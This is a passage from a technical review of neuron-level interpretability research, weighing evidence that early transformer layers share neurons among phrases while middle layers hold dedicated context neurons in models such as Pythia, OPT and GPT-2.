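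Gurnee and colleagues also let the probes use more inputs. The error fell steadily as $k$, the number of inputs, grew, and then stopped falling at a fairly sharp point. They suggest this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound. Probes on neurons generally had lower error than probes on random mixtures. They think the comparison understates the advantage of neurons, because telling a phrase from its near misses is easy and the surrounding words may help the random mixtures.

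These results make it likely that phrases align with small groups of neurons, but superposition also requires more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did not count features, but argued that this condition holds because GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and most names span several tokens. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns the whole model, and nobody has listed the phrases that one early layer of Pythia represents.

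### Union and composition as rival explanations

A feature may take several neurons to detect without being in superposition. Suppose the best single neuron detects "is an athlete" poorly but five neurons together detect it well. The five might be polysemantic, or each might respond only to athletes in one sport, which would make "athlete" a union of narrower features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to particular types of athlete, but on further inspection most of these responded to anything related to the sport, and the one for hockey players appeared to respond to Canada.

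A feature can also be a composition of several conditions that must all hold at once. "Living female soccer player" could depend on one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. The three together would detect the full description well, but any one alone would detect it poorly, even though none of them is polysemantic.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed checking which neurons activate together. In a union, each example should activate only one neuron, as when a basketball player activates the basketball neuron but not the baseball neuron. In superposition, all the neurons should activate on the same example. This test rules out a union for "social security", since all three neurons activate on it. It can't rule out a composition, as the researchers acknowledged, because its parts also activate together.

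The other triggers are better evidence against composition. If "social security" were a composition of, say, "government programme" and "ends in 'security'", each neuron should activate on other government programmes or on other phrases ending in "security". The near misses rule out the second possibility, and triggers as varied as those of 70M.L1.N111 make a single broad theme unlikely. This argument depends on people judging that the triggers are unrelated, and Tigges and colleagues have cautioned that such judgements can change once someone understands the computation. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for unions and compositions only within a layer, although models almost certainly build some features across several layers.

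### Idle neurons and single-word neurons in OPT

Voita and colleagues didn't begin with a list of phrases. They recorded when each neuron in the OPT models was active, and sorted neurons with these rules:

| Kind of neuron | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dead | Never active on more than 20 million tokens of varied text |
| Token detector | One to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations, and it is active at least 95% of the time when one of them appears |
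| Trigram detector | The same two 95% conditions, with 1 to 50 three-token sequences |
| Positional | Whether it is active depends measurably on the token's position |

Dead neurons were common in the first half of the models' layers, and the second half had essentially none. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons were also active least often. Larger models had more dead neurons.

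The number of token detectors also grew with model size, and their distribution over layers changed. In models below 13 billion parameters, the number per layer rose over the first layers and then fell. Larger models had many from the first layer. In the 66-billion-parameter model, the detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens. Those in all layers together covered more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it had not.

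Most token detectors suppress the token they detect, as the "title" neuron does. The residual stream at a position starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one. Voita and colleagues concluded that these neurons directly remove information about the current token, whereas researchers had generally assumed that later additions to the stream gradually outweigh it. One neuron in layer 5 detects "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather". Another in layer 10 detects "school", promotes "district", and suppresses "school" and "schools".

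More than 80% of the detectors point away from their triggers, whereas we would expect about half to do so if the vocabulary rankings were pure noise. These rankings can still be unreliable in early layers.

To find positional neurons, Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between a neuron's being active and the token's position. If $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is how often it is active overall, and $T$ is the number of positions, then

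$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

This measure is zero if position makes no difference and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, for a neuron that is always active at half of the positions and never at the others. The threshold was 0.05, at most 7% of that maximum, so the category includes neurons that depend only partly on position. Some neurons depend on it almost completely. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons are each active in a repeating set of position ranges, and together they cover all 2,048 positions.

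Each of these ten neurons simply responds to position. Because they activate on any word in the right place, they would look extremely polysemantic to anyone who judged them by the text that activates them. Positional neurons like these could not have confounded the compound-word test, since every passage in it had the same length and the probe always used the last token.

### How the three kinds of neuron can coexist

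The compound-word search would have missed OPT's token detectors even if Pythia had many of them. A neuron that detects "security" also activates on "national security", so it fails on half of the near misses and scores about 0.5. The rule for token detectors excludes neurons that respond to more than five tokens, and it excludes any neuron that activates on "security" only after "social", because that neuron would be inactive for most occurrences of "security". Each study could therefore have found only its own kind of neuron in a layer that contained both.

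The 66-billion-parameter model has enough neurons for both. Each layer has about 37,000, so a layer where 70% are dead still has about 11,000 live ones. If the model's 5,351 token detectors were spread evenly over the 32 layers of the lower half, each layer would have about 170, or 1.5% of the live neurons in such a layer. Many other live neurons also respond to only one to five tokens, but not every time those tokens appear, perhaps because they depend on the preceding words. The rest respond to more tokens, and Voita and colleagues did not examine whether those tokens are related.

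Even a trigram detector might respond to unrelated sequences. A neuron can qualify as one with up to 50 different three-token sequences, which need not have anything in common. If a neuron's sequences included "the living room" and "high blood pressure", Voita and colleagues would count it as specialised, while Gurnee and colleagues would call it polysemantic.

It is harder to explain why a layer would share some neurons among phrases while leaving other neurons idle. The idle neurons may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. A phrase that occurs on average once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million. Voita and colleagues raised this possibility and argued that it would support their view, because such neurons would be dedicated to very specific features. That doesn't quite follow, since a neuron could also be shared among several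 rare phrases.

The two groups also made opposite assumptions about how much an early layer has to represent. Voita and colleagues suggested that shallow patterns are few enough to list, so early layers have a low ratio of concepts to neurons and can dedicate neurons to single concepts. Gurnee and colleagues argued that the set of useful phrases is enormous, so phrases have to share neurons. I think both are right, but about different features. OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The lower half of its 66-billion-parameter model has more than 20 neurons for every token, but there are 2.5 billion possible two-token sequences. A model of that size could give many words their own neurons and still have to share neurons among phrases.

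Model size would then matter a lot. Pythia 70M has only 12,288 neurons, about one for every four tokens in its vocabulary, so it could not dedicate neurons to most words even if it used them for nothing else. Across the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found that the number of neurons needed to detect a compound word barely changed with size. In OPT, the number of trigrams with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters, well above the size of the largest Pythia model they tested.

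### ReLU, the counting rule and the model family

ReLU makes dead neurons possible in a way that GELU does not, because ReLU's slope is zero for negative inputs. A neuron whose input is negative on all the training text therefore receives no learning signal and stays off. However, the OPT model with 350 million parameters uses ReLU and has no dead neurons. Unlike the rest of the OPT family, it normalises the residual stream after each block instead of before. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that, in trained ReLU transformers for text and images, each input activated few neurons, but every neuron activated for some input.

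Penalizing activations during training can also make neurons inactive. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested such a penalty. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens, with no evident harm to performance. A large share of inactive neurons is therefore weak evidence that a layer has nothing more to represent.

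The counting rule has a larger effect on the number of dead neurons. GELU outputs are almost never exactly zero, so a strict on/off count would find almost no inactive neurons in Pythia. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) demonstrates this effect in small networks that are not language models. In a plain MLP with GELU, 63% of the inputs to the nonlinearity were negative, but only 3% of the outputs counted as zero. After GELU was replaced with ReLU and the network was trained for one more epoch, 70% of the outputs were zero, while accuracy barely changed (from 51.5% to 51.6%). *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that current models, which mostly use gated neurons, have no exact zeros either, although many of their activations are negligible.

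This could explain why researchers report dead neurons in OPT and not in Pythia, but it can't explain the token detectors. An on/off count treats faint and strong activations the same, so a neuron that responds strongly to "school" and faintly to a hundred other words doesn't count as dedicated to one word. More than 5,000 neurons qualified despite this strict rule.

Differences between the model families probably explain some of the rest. The split words that Busigin and Pinter tested took more layers to reassemble in OPT, which learns its position vectors, than in Pythia, which uses rotary encoding. Pythia models of three sizes had closed 80% of the gap between bad and good cases by layer 3, while OPT took until layer 7 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and layer 10 in the 6.7-billion one. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were also slow. They learn position vectors as OPT does but use GELU, so the nonlinearity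 doesn't seem to be the cause. If phrases take as long to assemble as split words, OPT's first layers still process mostly separate tokens at a depth where Pythia's have already combined them. OPT would then need more token detectors in its early layers.

Which layers remove the current token may also depend on the model family. Gerstner and Schütze found such removal mainly in the late layers of gated models, but they note that earlier work on GPT-2 found it mostly in the early layers, which is closer to the OPT result. GPT-2 uses GELU, so early removal does not require ReLU. But GPT-2 and OPT both have ungated neurons and learned position vectors, and either could explain the early removal. Looking for it in Pythia, which has ungated neurons but uses rotary encoding, would help show which of the two is responsible.

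## Do middle layers have neurons dedicated to one feature?

Some neurons in Pythia are nearly dedicated to one feature. One activates almost only in Go code, and switching off a single neuron in the smallest model makes that model noticeably worse at predicting French text. Gurnee and colleagues call these context neurons because they stay active throughout text of one kind. They found these neurons with sparse probes, the same method that led them to the compound-word neurons. The compound-word neurons scored almost perfectly but turned out to have many unrelated triggers, so the case for dedicated neurons depends on the checks that followed the probing.

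### Averages first, then single tokens

The search covered 27 kinds of text: nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources within the Pile, such as patents, court opinions and Wikipedia. The natural-language text came from 28,084 passages of European Parliament proceedings, and the code came from 5,397 source files on GitHub. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over each passage and trained the probes on those averages. For code, they skipped the first 50 tokens of each file, which often contain a licence notice. The probes did worst on HTML and XML, probably because those files contain a lot of ordinary prose.

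A neuron that activates only on French nouns has a high average activation in French passages, so the average alone would make it look like a neuron for French in general. The researchers therefore recorded the activation at every token and compared the same token across contexts. Neuron 1B.L6.N3108, for example, activates on "return" only in Go, although the word is a keyword in many programming languages. Since "return" is also common in those languages, the neuron can't simply be detecting words that are common in Go.

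Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons help the model tell apart different uses of one token, such as "die" in English and in German. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) causally tests a similar idea in GPT-2, using words with two senses. The intact model chose the right sense 73% of the time. Switching off neurons that respond to only one sense cut this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than one point for neurons that respond to both. For "bank", switching off the neurons for the financial sense made sentences about finance harder to predict but had no effect on sentences about rivers. Because the test switched off neurons in groups, it doesn't show that any one neuron is responsible for a sense.

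### What happens without the neuron

To find out whether the model uses a context neuron, Gurnee and colleagues ablated it, fixing its activation at zero for every token, and measured the change in loss. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gave to the correct next token. Ablating a context neuron raised the loss in its own context but barely changed it in others. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% in Pythia 70M, but only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B.

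If the loss on French were 3 in both models (an invented figure), an 8% increase would divide the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.27. The larger model's 0.2% increase would divide it by only 1.006, so that model depends very little on this neuron.

The obvious explanation is redundancy. Pythia 6.9B has 43 times as many neurons as Pythia 70M, and removing a French neuron from it had an effect 40 times smaller. This is roughly what we would expect if both models used the same share of their neurons to detect French, although two measurements can't establish such a rule. The extra neurons may not be duplicates, since Gurnee and colleagues also describe neuron splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several narrower ones. Where a small model has a neuron for words in capitals, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in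 Python code and shouting on the internet. Later layers might also compensate for the missing neuron. Sparse probes are poorly suited to deciding between these possibilities, because a probe that looks for the smallest useful set of neurons will tend to leave out duplicates.

Ablating many neurons at once shows that larger models do have neurons that matter for particular languages. According to *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), removing neurons specific to one language or culture from Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-12B mainly harmed predictions for that language or culture, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) also intervenes on language neurons in groups, using the top and bottom 1,000 for each language. This fits the idea that large models spread a language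 over many neurons, but intervening on a group doesn't show what each neuron in it responds to.

Calling the neuron "dedicated" to French can mean that it responds only to French, or that the model relies on this neuron in particular to track French. The 0.2% result is evidence against the second claim in the larger model, but it has no bearing on the first, since a hundred neurons could each respond only to French.

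Ablating neurons for facts about people had even less effect. Probes had found individual neurons whose activations at a person's surname distinguished men from women or living people from dead ones. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a few worked examples, had it classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive, and ablated these neurons one at a time. Performance hardly changed. They suggested that other neurons may carry the same information, or that the model may have computed the fact earlier and the neuron merely responds to it. In the second case, a neuron could be perfectly monosemantic and still contribute almost nothing to the model's answer.

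### The German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed a context neuron in Pythia 70M through training. The neuron is number 669 in layer 3, the fourth of the model's six layers. A threshold on its activation separated German from English with an F1 of 0.97. They ablated it by fixing its activation at its average on English text, which removes the signal that the text is German but keeps any constant output that later layers rely on. In the fully trained model, this raised the loss on German by more than 10%.

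They divided this effect into two parts. The direct effect is how the neuron's own contribution to the residual stream changes the final token scores. To measure it, they ablated the neuron but kept the activations of all later layers at their values from a normal run. The indirect effect passes through later layers. To measure it, they left the neuron intact but set the activations of the later layers to their values from a run with the neuron ablated. Both effects were large.

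The direct effect is simple, because the neuron's output vector raises the scores of common German tokens and barely changes those of common English ones. The indirect effect depends on later neurons that recognise and continue German n-grams, but only when the German neuron is active. An idealised version extends the "Eiffel Tower" neuron from earlier. Let $x$ and $y$ equal 1 when the first and second tokens of a phrase are present, and let $g$ equal 1 when the German neuron is active. A later neuron could compute

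$$\text{ReLU}(x + y + g - 2)$$

Its activation is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so the same letters in an English text would not activate it. Quirke and colleagues note that in the real mechanism, the n-gram detectors do not correspond to single neurons, so a neuron that seems dedicated to German works together with phrase detection spread over several neurons.

They tested the combination on 189 three-token sequences, placing each after 20 random tokens from the hundred most common in German. The random tokens showed that the text was German but gave no other useful clue. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences. They had selected sequences for which the neuron mattered, so this result is not typical of German phrases.

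A large ablation effect shows that the trained model relies on the German neuron, but not that it needed a dedicated neuron to do the task. The model learned to predict the sequences early in training, at around the tenth saved checkpoint, when removing the neuron had almost no effect on those predictions. By checkpoint 13 the neuron identified German with an F1 of 0.9, but ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. The model's predictions of the sequences hardly improved as this dependence grew. Quirke and colleagues suspect that this arrangement reduces interference between phrases, but they didn't test this.

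They also found 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's total, that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training. Most of them soon stopped distinguishing German, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. A high F1 score is thus a poor guide to whether the model uses a neuron. The probes also compared German only with English, so a neuron that activated equally on German and Dutch would have scored just as well. The nine-language test that Gurnee and colleagues ran included Dutch, so it would have caught that mistake.

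### Context neurons in a first layer

Context neurons can also appear outside the middle layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found hundreds in the first of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Unlike Pythia, GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP block in each layer, so its first MLP block receives information about the preceding text.

Six attention heads, which are units within the attention block, supply most of what these neurons need. These heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Gibson approximates the share that a head gives to the token $x_i$ at position $i$ as

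$$\frac{p_i\, c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, c(x_j)}$$

where $p_i$ depends on the position and $c(x_i)$ on the token. Because the sum below the line runs over many tokens, and none of them dominates it, it stays fairly stable over the course of a text. Gibson replaced it with a constant measured on one sample text. The combined input from the six heads to neuron $n$ then becomes a weighted tally:

$$\sum_i p_i\, s_n(x_i)$$

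Here $s_n(x_i)$ is a fixed score for each token, which Gibson could compute for the whole vocabulary from the model's weights. For neuron 704, "favour", "NHS" and "Melbourne" have high positive scores, while "favor", "GOP" and "Texas" have strongly negative ones. The neuron adds up evidence that a text is in Commonwealth rather than American English. It had not been active on the sample text, so the method can find neurons for contexts missing from the sample.

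The tally matched the heads' real input well, with a median correlation of 0.95 across 1,000 web texts. It was less accurate for the Bible, where very common words such as "the" and "of" appear unusually often.

The neurons with a known position are at quite different depths:

| What the neuron responds to | Model | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth English (704) | GPT-2 Small | 1st of 12 | 8% |
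| Passive verbs (8915) | Pythia 6.9B | 9th of 32 | 28% |
| Most other verbs (7566) | Pythia 6.9B | 10th of 32 | 31% |
| Go code (3108) | Pythia 1B | 7th of 16 | 44% |
| German (669) | Pythia 70M | 4th of 6 | 67% |

Only the Go neuron is close to the centre of its model. The German neuron is in a middle layer if the last third of the model begins after it, but its model has only six layers, so moving one layer changes the relative depth by 17 percentage points. The two verb neurons are just past the first quarter. Gurnee and colleagues do not give the French neuron's layer in their text, so their description of it is evidence about context neurons but not about depth.

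The results for GPT-2 Small show that context detection can begin in the first layer, but they don't show that any neuron there is dedicated to one context. Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and measured only the input from six heads. A neuron's full activation also depends on the current token, so neuron 704 might also activate on particular unrelated words. Some of the lists of high-scoring tokens are mixed. Neuron 254 has high scores for "knife", "suspect" and "detained", but also for "football", "basketball" and "concert". The topic labels were written by a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which was instructed to set aside tokens that seemed out of place as "leniencies", so the neurons may be less consistent than their labels suggest. Several topics also overlap. Neurons 28, 141 and 184 all respond to programming, which suggests that even a small model can use several neurons for closely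 related contexts.

### How exclusive is a context neuron?

The French neuron also activates on French names in text that is not French, and on other tokens strongly linked to France. Many of the code neurons stop activating inside comments, even though comments are part of the source file. Gurnee and colleagues ask what "French" should mean here, which cannot be determined from the activations alone. The activations on names are errors if the feature is "this text is in French", but they are correct detections if it is closer to "something French is present", in which case the neuron is monosemantic.

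The two verb neurons in the table raise the same difficulty. Neuron 8915 activates on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that modify nouns. Neuron 7566 activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category or seems to combine unrelated things. A probe for "verb" or "passive verb" gives both neurons imperfect scores, which someone could easily mistake for polysemanticity.

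High scores can be misleading too. A neuron found by probing for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95. When Gurnee and colleagues counted all its activations, fewer than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

The score was so high because the test contained far more paper titles than ordinary text does. For example, if paper titles make up 0.10% of all tokens, section titles make up 0.11%, and the neuron activates on both, then only 48% of its activations in ordinary text are on paper titles. In a test where 26% of the tokens come from paper titles and the rest are random other tokens, section titles make up just 0.08% of the tokens, so the same neuron's precision rises to 99.7%.

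Paper titles and section titles are related, so this neuron is better described as a title neuron than as a polysemantic one. An unrelated trigger would have been just as easy to miss. The natural-language test contained about 14 million tokens, roughly 13 million of them not French. If the French neuron had activated on a thousand of those for some other reason, that would be 0.008% of the non-French tokens, far too few to notice in a plot of the distribution. All the passages also came from parliamentary proceedings, so a neuron that responded to French and to cooking recipes in any language would have looked like a pure French neuron, as would one that responded only to French political speech.

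Ablation doesn't solve this problem, because it measures an average effect. If a neuron's second feature appears once in a million tokens, removing the neuron could ruin the model's prediction each time without visibly changing the loss. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at a neuron's strongest activations within kinds of text where its supposed feature should be absent. That can uncover a second meaning, but finding none is only moderate evidence that there isn't one. They also point out that a very common feature could share its neuron with a rare one with little interference, provided that the two seldom occur together. A neuron for Python code could then have a rare second meaning.

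Some neurons respond to one feature but have more than one use, so they look simpler when judged by the texts that activate them than by their outputs. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. Their output vectors raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones, as expected before a new sentence. But they also promote a few lowercase tokens, including "amazon" and "wordpress", which can follow a full stop in a web address.

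### From a few neurons to a whole layer

Gurnee and colleagues chose to study contexts because they expected contexts to have dedicated neurons. They published 24 context neurons from models with about 1.3 million neurons in total. These examples show that highly specialised neurons exist, but they can't show that such neurons are common. Even if all 27 kinds of text had a perfectly dedicated neuron in the same layer of Pythia 1B, those neurons would make up only 0.3% of the layer, and the rest could be as polysemantic as the compound-word neurons.

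Some features the researchers tested had no dedicated neuron. Single neurons were poor at detecting false statements, and probes kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy. The researchers suspected that even this result reflected how unexpected the ending was rather than a feature for falsehood. Prefixes and suffixes had no dedicated neurons either, perhaps because each token's embedding already contains that information.

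These results are also hard to compare with those from early layers, because the type of feature changes along with the depth. The main evidence for sharing in early layers comes from phrases, while the main evidence for dedicated neurons in middle layers comes from contexts. Gurnee and colleagues did train probes for every feature at every layer, but a good probe score can't distinguish a dedicated neuron from a shared one, as the compound-word neurons showed. A fair comparison would require looking for shared phrase neurons in the middle layers too, and checking whether early context neurons, such as those in GPT-2 Small, have unrelated triggers.

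One way to reduce this bias is to select neurons without a list of features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights and looks for neurons whose activations match across models. The researchers expected these recurring neurons to be monosemantic more often than others. They could still be an unusual minority, so the method is better for finding monosemantic neurons than for estimating how many a layer has.

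A random sample is better for estimating how common such neurons are. Ye and colleagues found eight conceptual neurons among 50 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which suggests, given the sample size, that such neurons make up between 8 and 29% of that layer. The neurons without a clear pattern need not be polysemantic, but these figures are little evidence that a typical middle-layer neuron is dedicated to one recognisable feature.

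## Why would early layers share neurons between features when middle layers do not?

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the layers detect. Early layers mostly detect phrases, whereas middle layers detect contexts, and only features for phrases can share neurons with little harm. This explanation doesn't depend on depth, so a middle layer that mostly detected phrases should share neurons between features too.

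### What makes phrases easy to share

If only one in a thousand of the 2.5 billion possible two-token sequences were worth detecting, there would still be 2.5 million useful pairs, or about 19 for every neuron in the first quarter of Pythia 6.9B's layers.

Phrases of the same length also exclude one another, because only one can end at a given token. (Sequences of different lengths can coincide, as "York Times" and "New York Times" do.)

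A phrase is also either present or absent. A neuron that detects a two-token phrase can activate much more strongly when both tokens are present than when only one is, which leaves little noise for later layers to filter out.

Contexts are fewer, and each helps predict most of the tokens in a passage, so an error in detecting one can harm many predictions. Two contexts can also occur together, as in a French text about cooking. Although a text either is or isn't in French, a model may have to combine many small clues to tell. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such a feature behaves like a continuous estimate of probability, and that keeping it free of interference justifies giving it a whole neuron.

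### Two kinds of interference

Let features A and B have directions of length 1 that overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.3. The model measures A by taking the dot product of its activations with A's direction:

| Features present | Measured strength of A | Correct strength of A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.3 | 1 |

Alternating interference is the false signal for A, here 0.3, that appears when B is present without A. A single neuron can remove it by computing $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.3)/0.7$, where $x$ is the measured strength of A. The result is 0 for B alone and 1 for A alone.

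Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present, which makes the same neuron output 1.43 instead of 1. To correct this, the model would have to give the same output for inputs of 1 and 1.3 while still ignoring 0.3, but ReLU and GELU both keep rising as their input grows. A second neuron could subtract the excess, but that would use up the neuron that sharing was supposed to save.

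How often each kind of interference occurs depends on how common the features are. If A and B are independent and each is present with probability $p$, exactly one is present (alternating interference) with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both are present (simultaneous interference) with probability $p^2$. At $p = 1\%$, these probabilities are 1.98% and 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to $p$, so halving $p$ halves the benefit and roughly halves alternating interference, but cuts simultaneous interference to a quarter. Sharing a neuron therefore gives more benefit relative to interference when features are rare.

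However, the $p^2$ applies to each pair of features, and a neuron that responds to many features has many pairs. If 1,000 independent features share a neuron and each is present 0.1% of the time, then whenever one is present, there is a 63% chance that at least one other is too. Mutually exclusive features never coincide, no matter how many share the neuron.

### Importance and rarity in toy models

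Elhage and colleagues tested when features share space by training tiny networks whose features they had defined themselves. Each network compressed a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector and then tried to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each feature was either absent or had a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always present stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When features were absent 80% of the time during training, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

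The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows where the trade-off comes from. The network can drop the less important feature B, or it can store A and B in opposite directions. If both have probability $p$ and importances $I_A$ and $I_B$, the expected losses work out as

$$\text{drop B:}\quad I_B\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{share:}\quad \frac{p^2\,(I_A + I_B)}{6}$$

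Sharing adds no loss when only one feature is present, because ReLU removes the negative signal that it produces for the other. All the loss comes from inputs where both are present, which is why it scales with $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that each feature is present. If the features are equally important, sharing has the lower loss whenever $p$ is below 57%. That limit falls to 16% if B is a tenth as important as A, and to 2% if it is a hundredth as important. An important feature should therefore have its own dimension unless the features that would share it are rare. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained switched abruptly between these solutions, as the calculation predicts.

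They also varied which features occurred together. Networks tended to place features that always occurred together at right angles, where they don't interfere, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions along one dimension. This supports the idea that mutually exclusive features are the natural ones to share a neuron.

The amount of sharing depends on the toy model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses one in which many features either get a full dimension or go unrepresented. The networks of Elhage and colleagues rarely fitted more than five features into two dimensions. A later toy model by Henighan and colleagues, which memorised its training examples, fitted many more, perhaps because its features were binary, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that these features were also mutually exclusive.

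### Many features on a circle

With features that are both binary and mutually exclusive, two dimensions can hold any number. Gurnee and colleagues show this by spacing $n$ features evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$:

$$w_i = \alpha\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{n}\right)$$

Each feature has its own neuron, which uses the feature's direction as its input weights. All the neurons have the same bias $b$. When only feature $i$ is present, the activation of neuron $j$ is

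$$\text{ReLU}\left(\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi (i-j)}{n} + b\right)$$

The correct neuron should have activation 1 and its nearest neighbours 0, which gives two equations:

$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n} + b = 0$$

Their solution is $\alpha^2 = 1/(1 - \cos(2\pi/n))$ and $b = 1 - \alpha^2$.

For six features, $\alpha^2 = 2$ and $b = -1$. The correct neuron's activation is $2 - 1 = 1$, and each neighbour, 60 degrees away, has activation $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The remaining neurons receive negative inputs, so ReLU sets their activations to zero. For twelve features, $\alpha^2 \approx 7.46$ and $b \approx -6.46$. The correct neuron again has activation 1, and each neighbour, now 30 degrees away, has activation $7.46 \times 0.866 - 6.46 = 0$.

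The construction fails if either assumption is false. Suppose features 0 and 2 of the six are present together. Their directions add up to exactly the direction of feature 1, so neuron 1 activates and the other five do not. No method of reading the vector could distinguish this case from feature 1 alone. A feature at half strength also goes undetected, since $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$. With twelve features, anything below 87% of full strength goes undetected. A context that builds up gradually from weak clues would be undetectable for most of the build-up.

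As the circle fills, the input weights grow and the bias becomes more negative. Gurnee and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the bias by the length (norm) of the input weights. The formula printed in their appendix, $\cos(2\pi/n)/(\cos(2\pi/n)-1)$, is the bias alone. The product is

$$b\,\lVert w\rVert = -\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\left(1-\cos(2\pi/n)\right)^{3/2}}$$

| Features on the circle | Weight norm $\alpha$ | Bias $b$ | Product |
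|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.41 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| 12 | 2.73 | −6.46 | −17.66 |
| 24 | 5.42 | −28.35 | −153.57 |

The slip doesn't change their argument, because the bias and the product both fall as features are added. The product just falls faster.

### Large weights and negative biases in Pythia

If crowded features require large input weights and strongly negative biases, it should be possible to find the crowded layers from a model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues computed the product of the two for every neuron in all seven Pythia models and plotted its distribution in each layer. Large weights with large negative biases were far more common in the early layers than in later ones. From this, they infer that the first 25% of MLP layers contain substantially more superposition than the rest. Unlike the compound-word search, this statistic doesn't depend on neurons chosen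 for their behaviour.

Its weakness is the step from crowding to shared neurons. Every neuron on the circle responds to exactly one feature, so all of them are monosemantic by the usual definition. The crowding is in the two-dimensional vector that the neurons read, which corresponds to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect similar weights when there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, and they think it plausible that neurons are shared when the residual stream is crowded. But they call the evidence suggestive and say that other factors could produce the same weights.

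Neurons also have to compute features, which is harder than storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes a proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. A layer of neurons may therefore handle fewer phrases than the circle suggests.

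Negative biases could instead come from detecting phrases. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ needs a bias of −1 even if it detects only one phrase. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) compares that design with one in which each neuron helps detect many pairs of inputs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, also with a bias of −1, and activates when at least two of them are present. Averaging the activations of the neurons that read both inputs in a pair then shows whether that pair is present.

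Both designs have the same bias but different weight norms. A dedicated neuron with two input weights of 1 has a norm of 1.41, while a shared neuron with 50 such weights has a norm of 7.07. The product of weight norm and bias would distinguish them if all neurons used the same scale, but they need not. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output vector by 10 makes the product 100 times larger without changing the neuron's contribution. For the GELU neurons in Pythia, the contribution stays only approximately the same.

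Trained toy models give a more direct reason to doubt the weight statistic. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a 64-dimensional input. Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases, which is the reverse of the assumption behind the weight statistic. Starting the biases near −1 reliably produced highly monosemantic networks. However, these networks had twice as many neurons as features, so they lacked the neuron shortage that is supposed to force sharing in early layers.

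Real models show a similar association. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that neurons whose activations recur across separately trained models usually have clear interpretations. They typically have larger weight norms and more negative biases than other neurons in the same layer. The most common type responds to a single word or word fragment and appears mostly in the first two layers. An early layer with many dedicated word detectors could therefore have the same large weight norms and negative biases as one full of shared phrase detectors.

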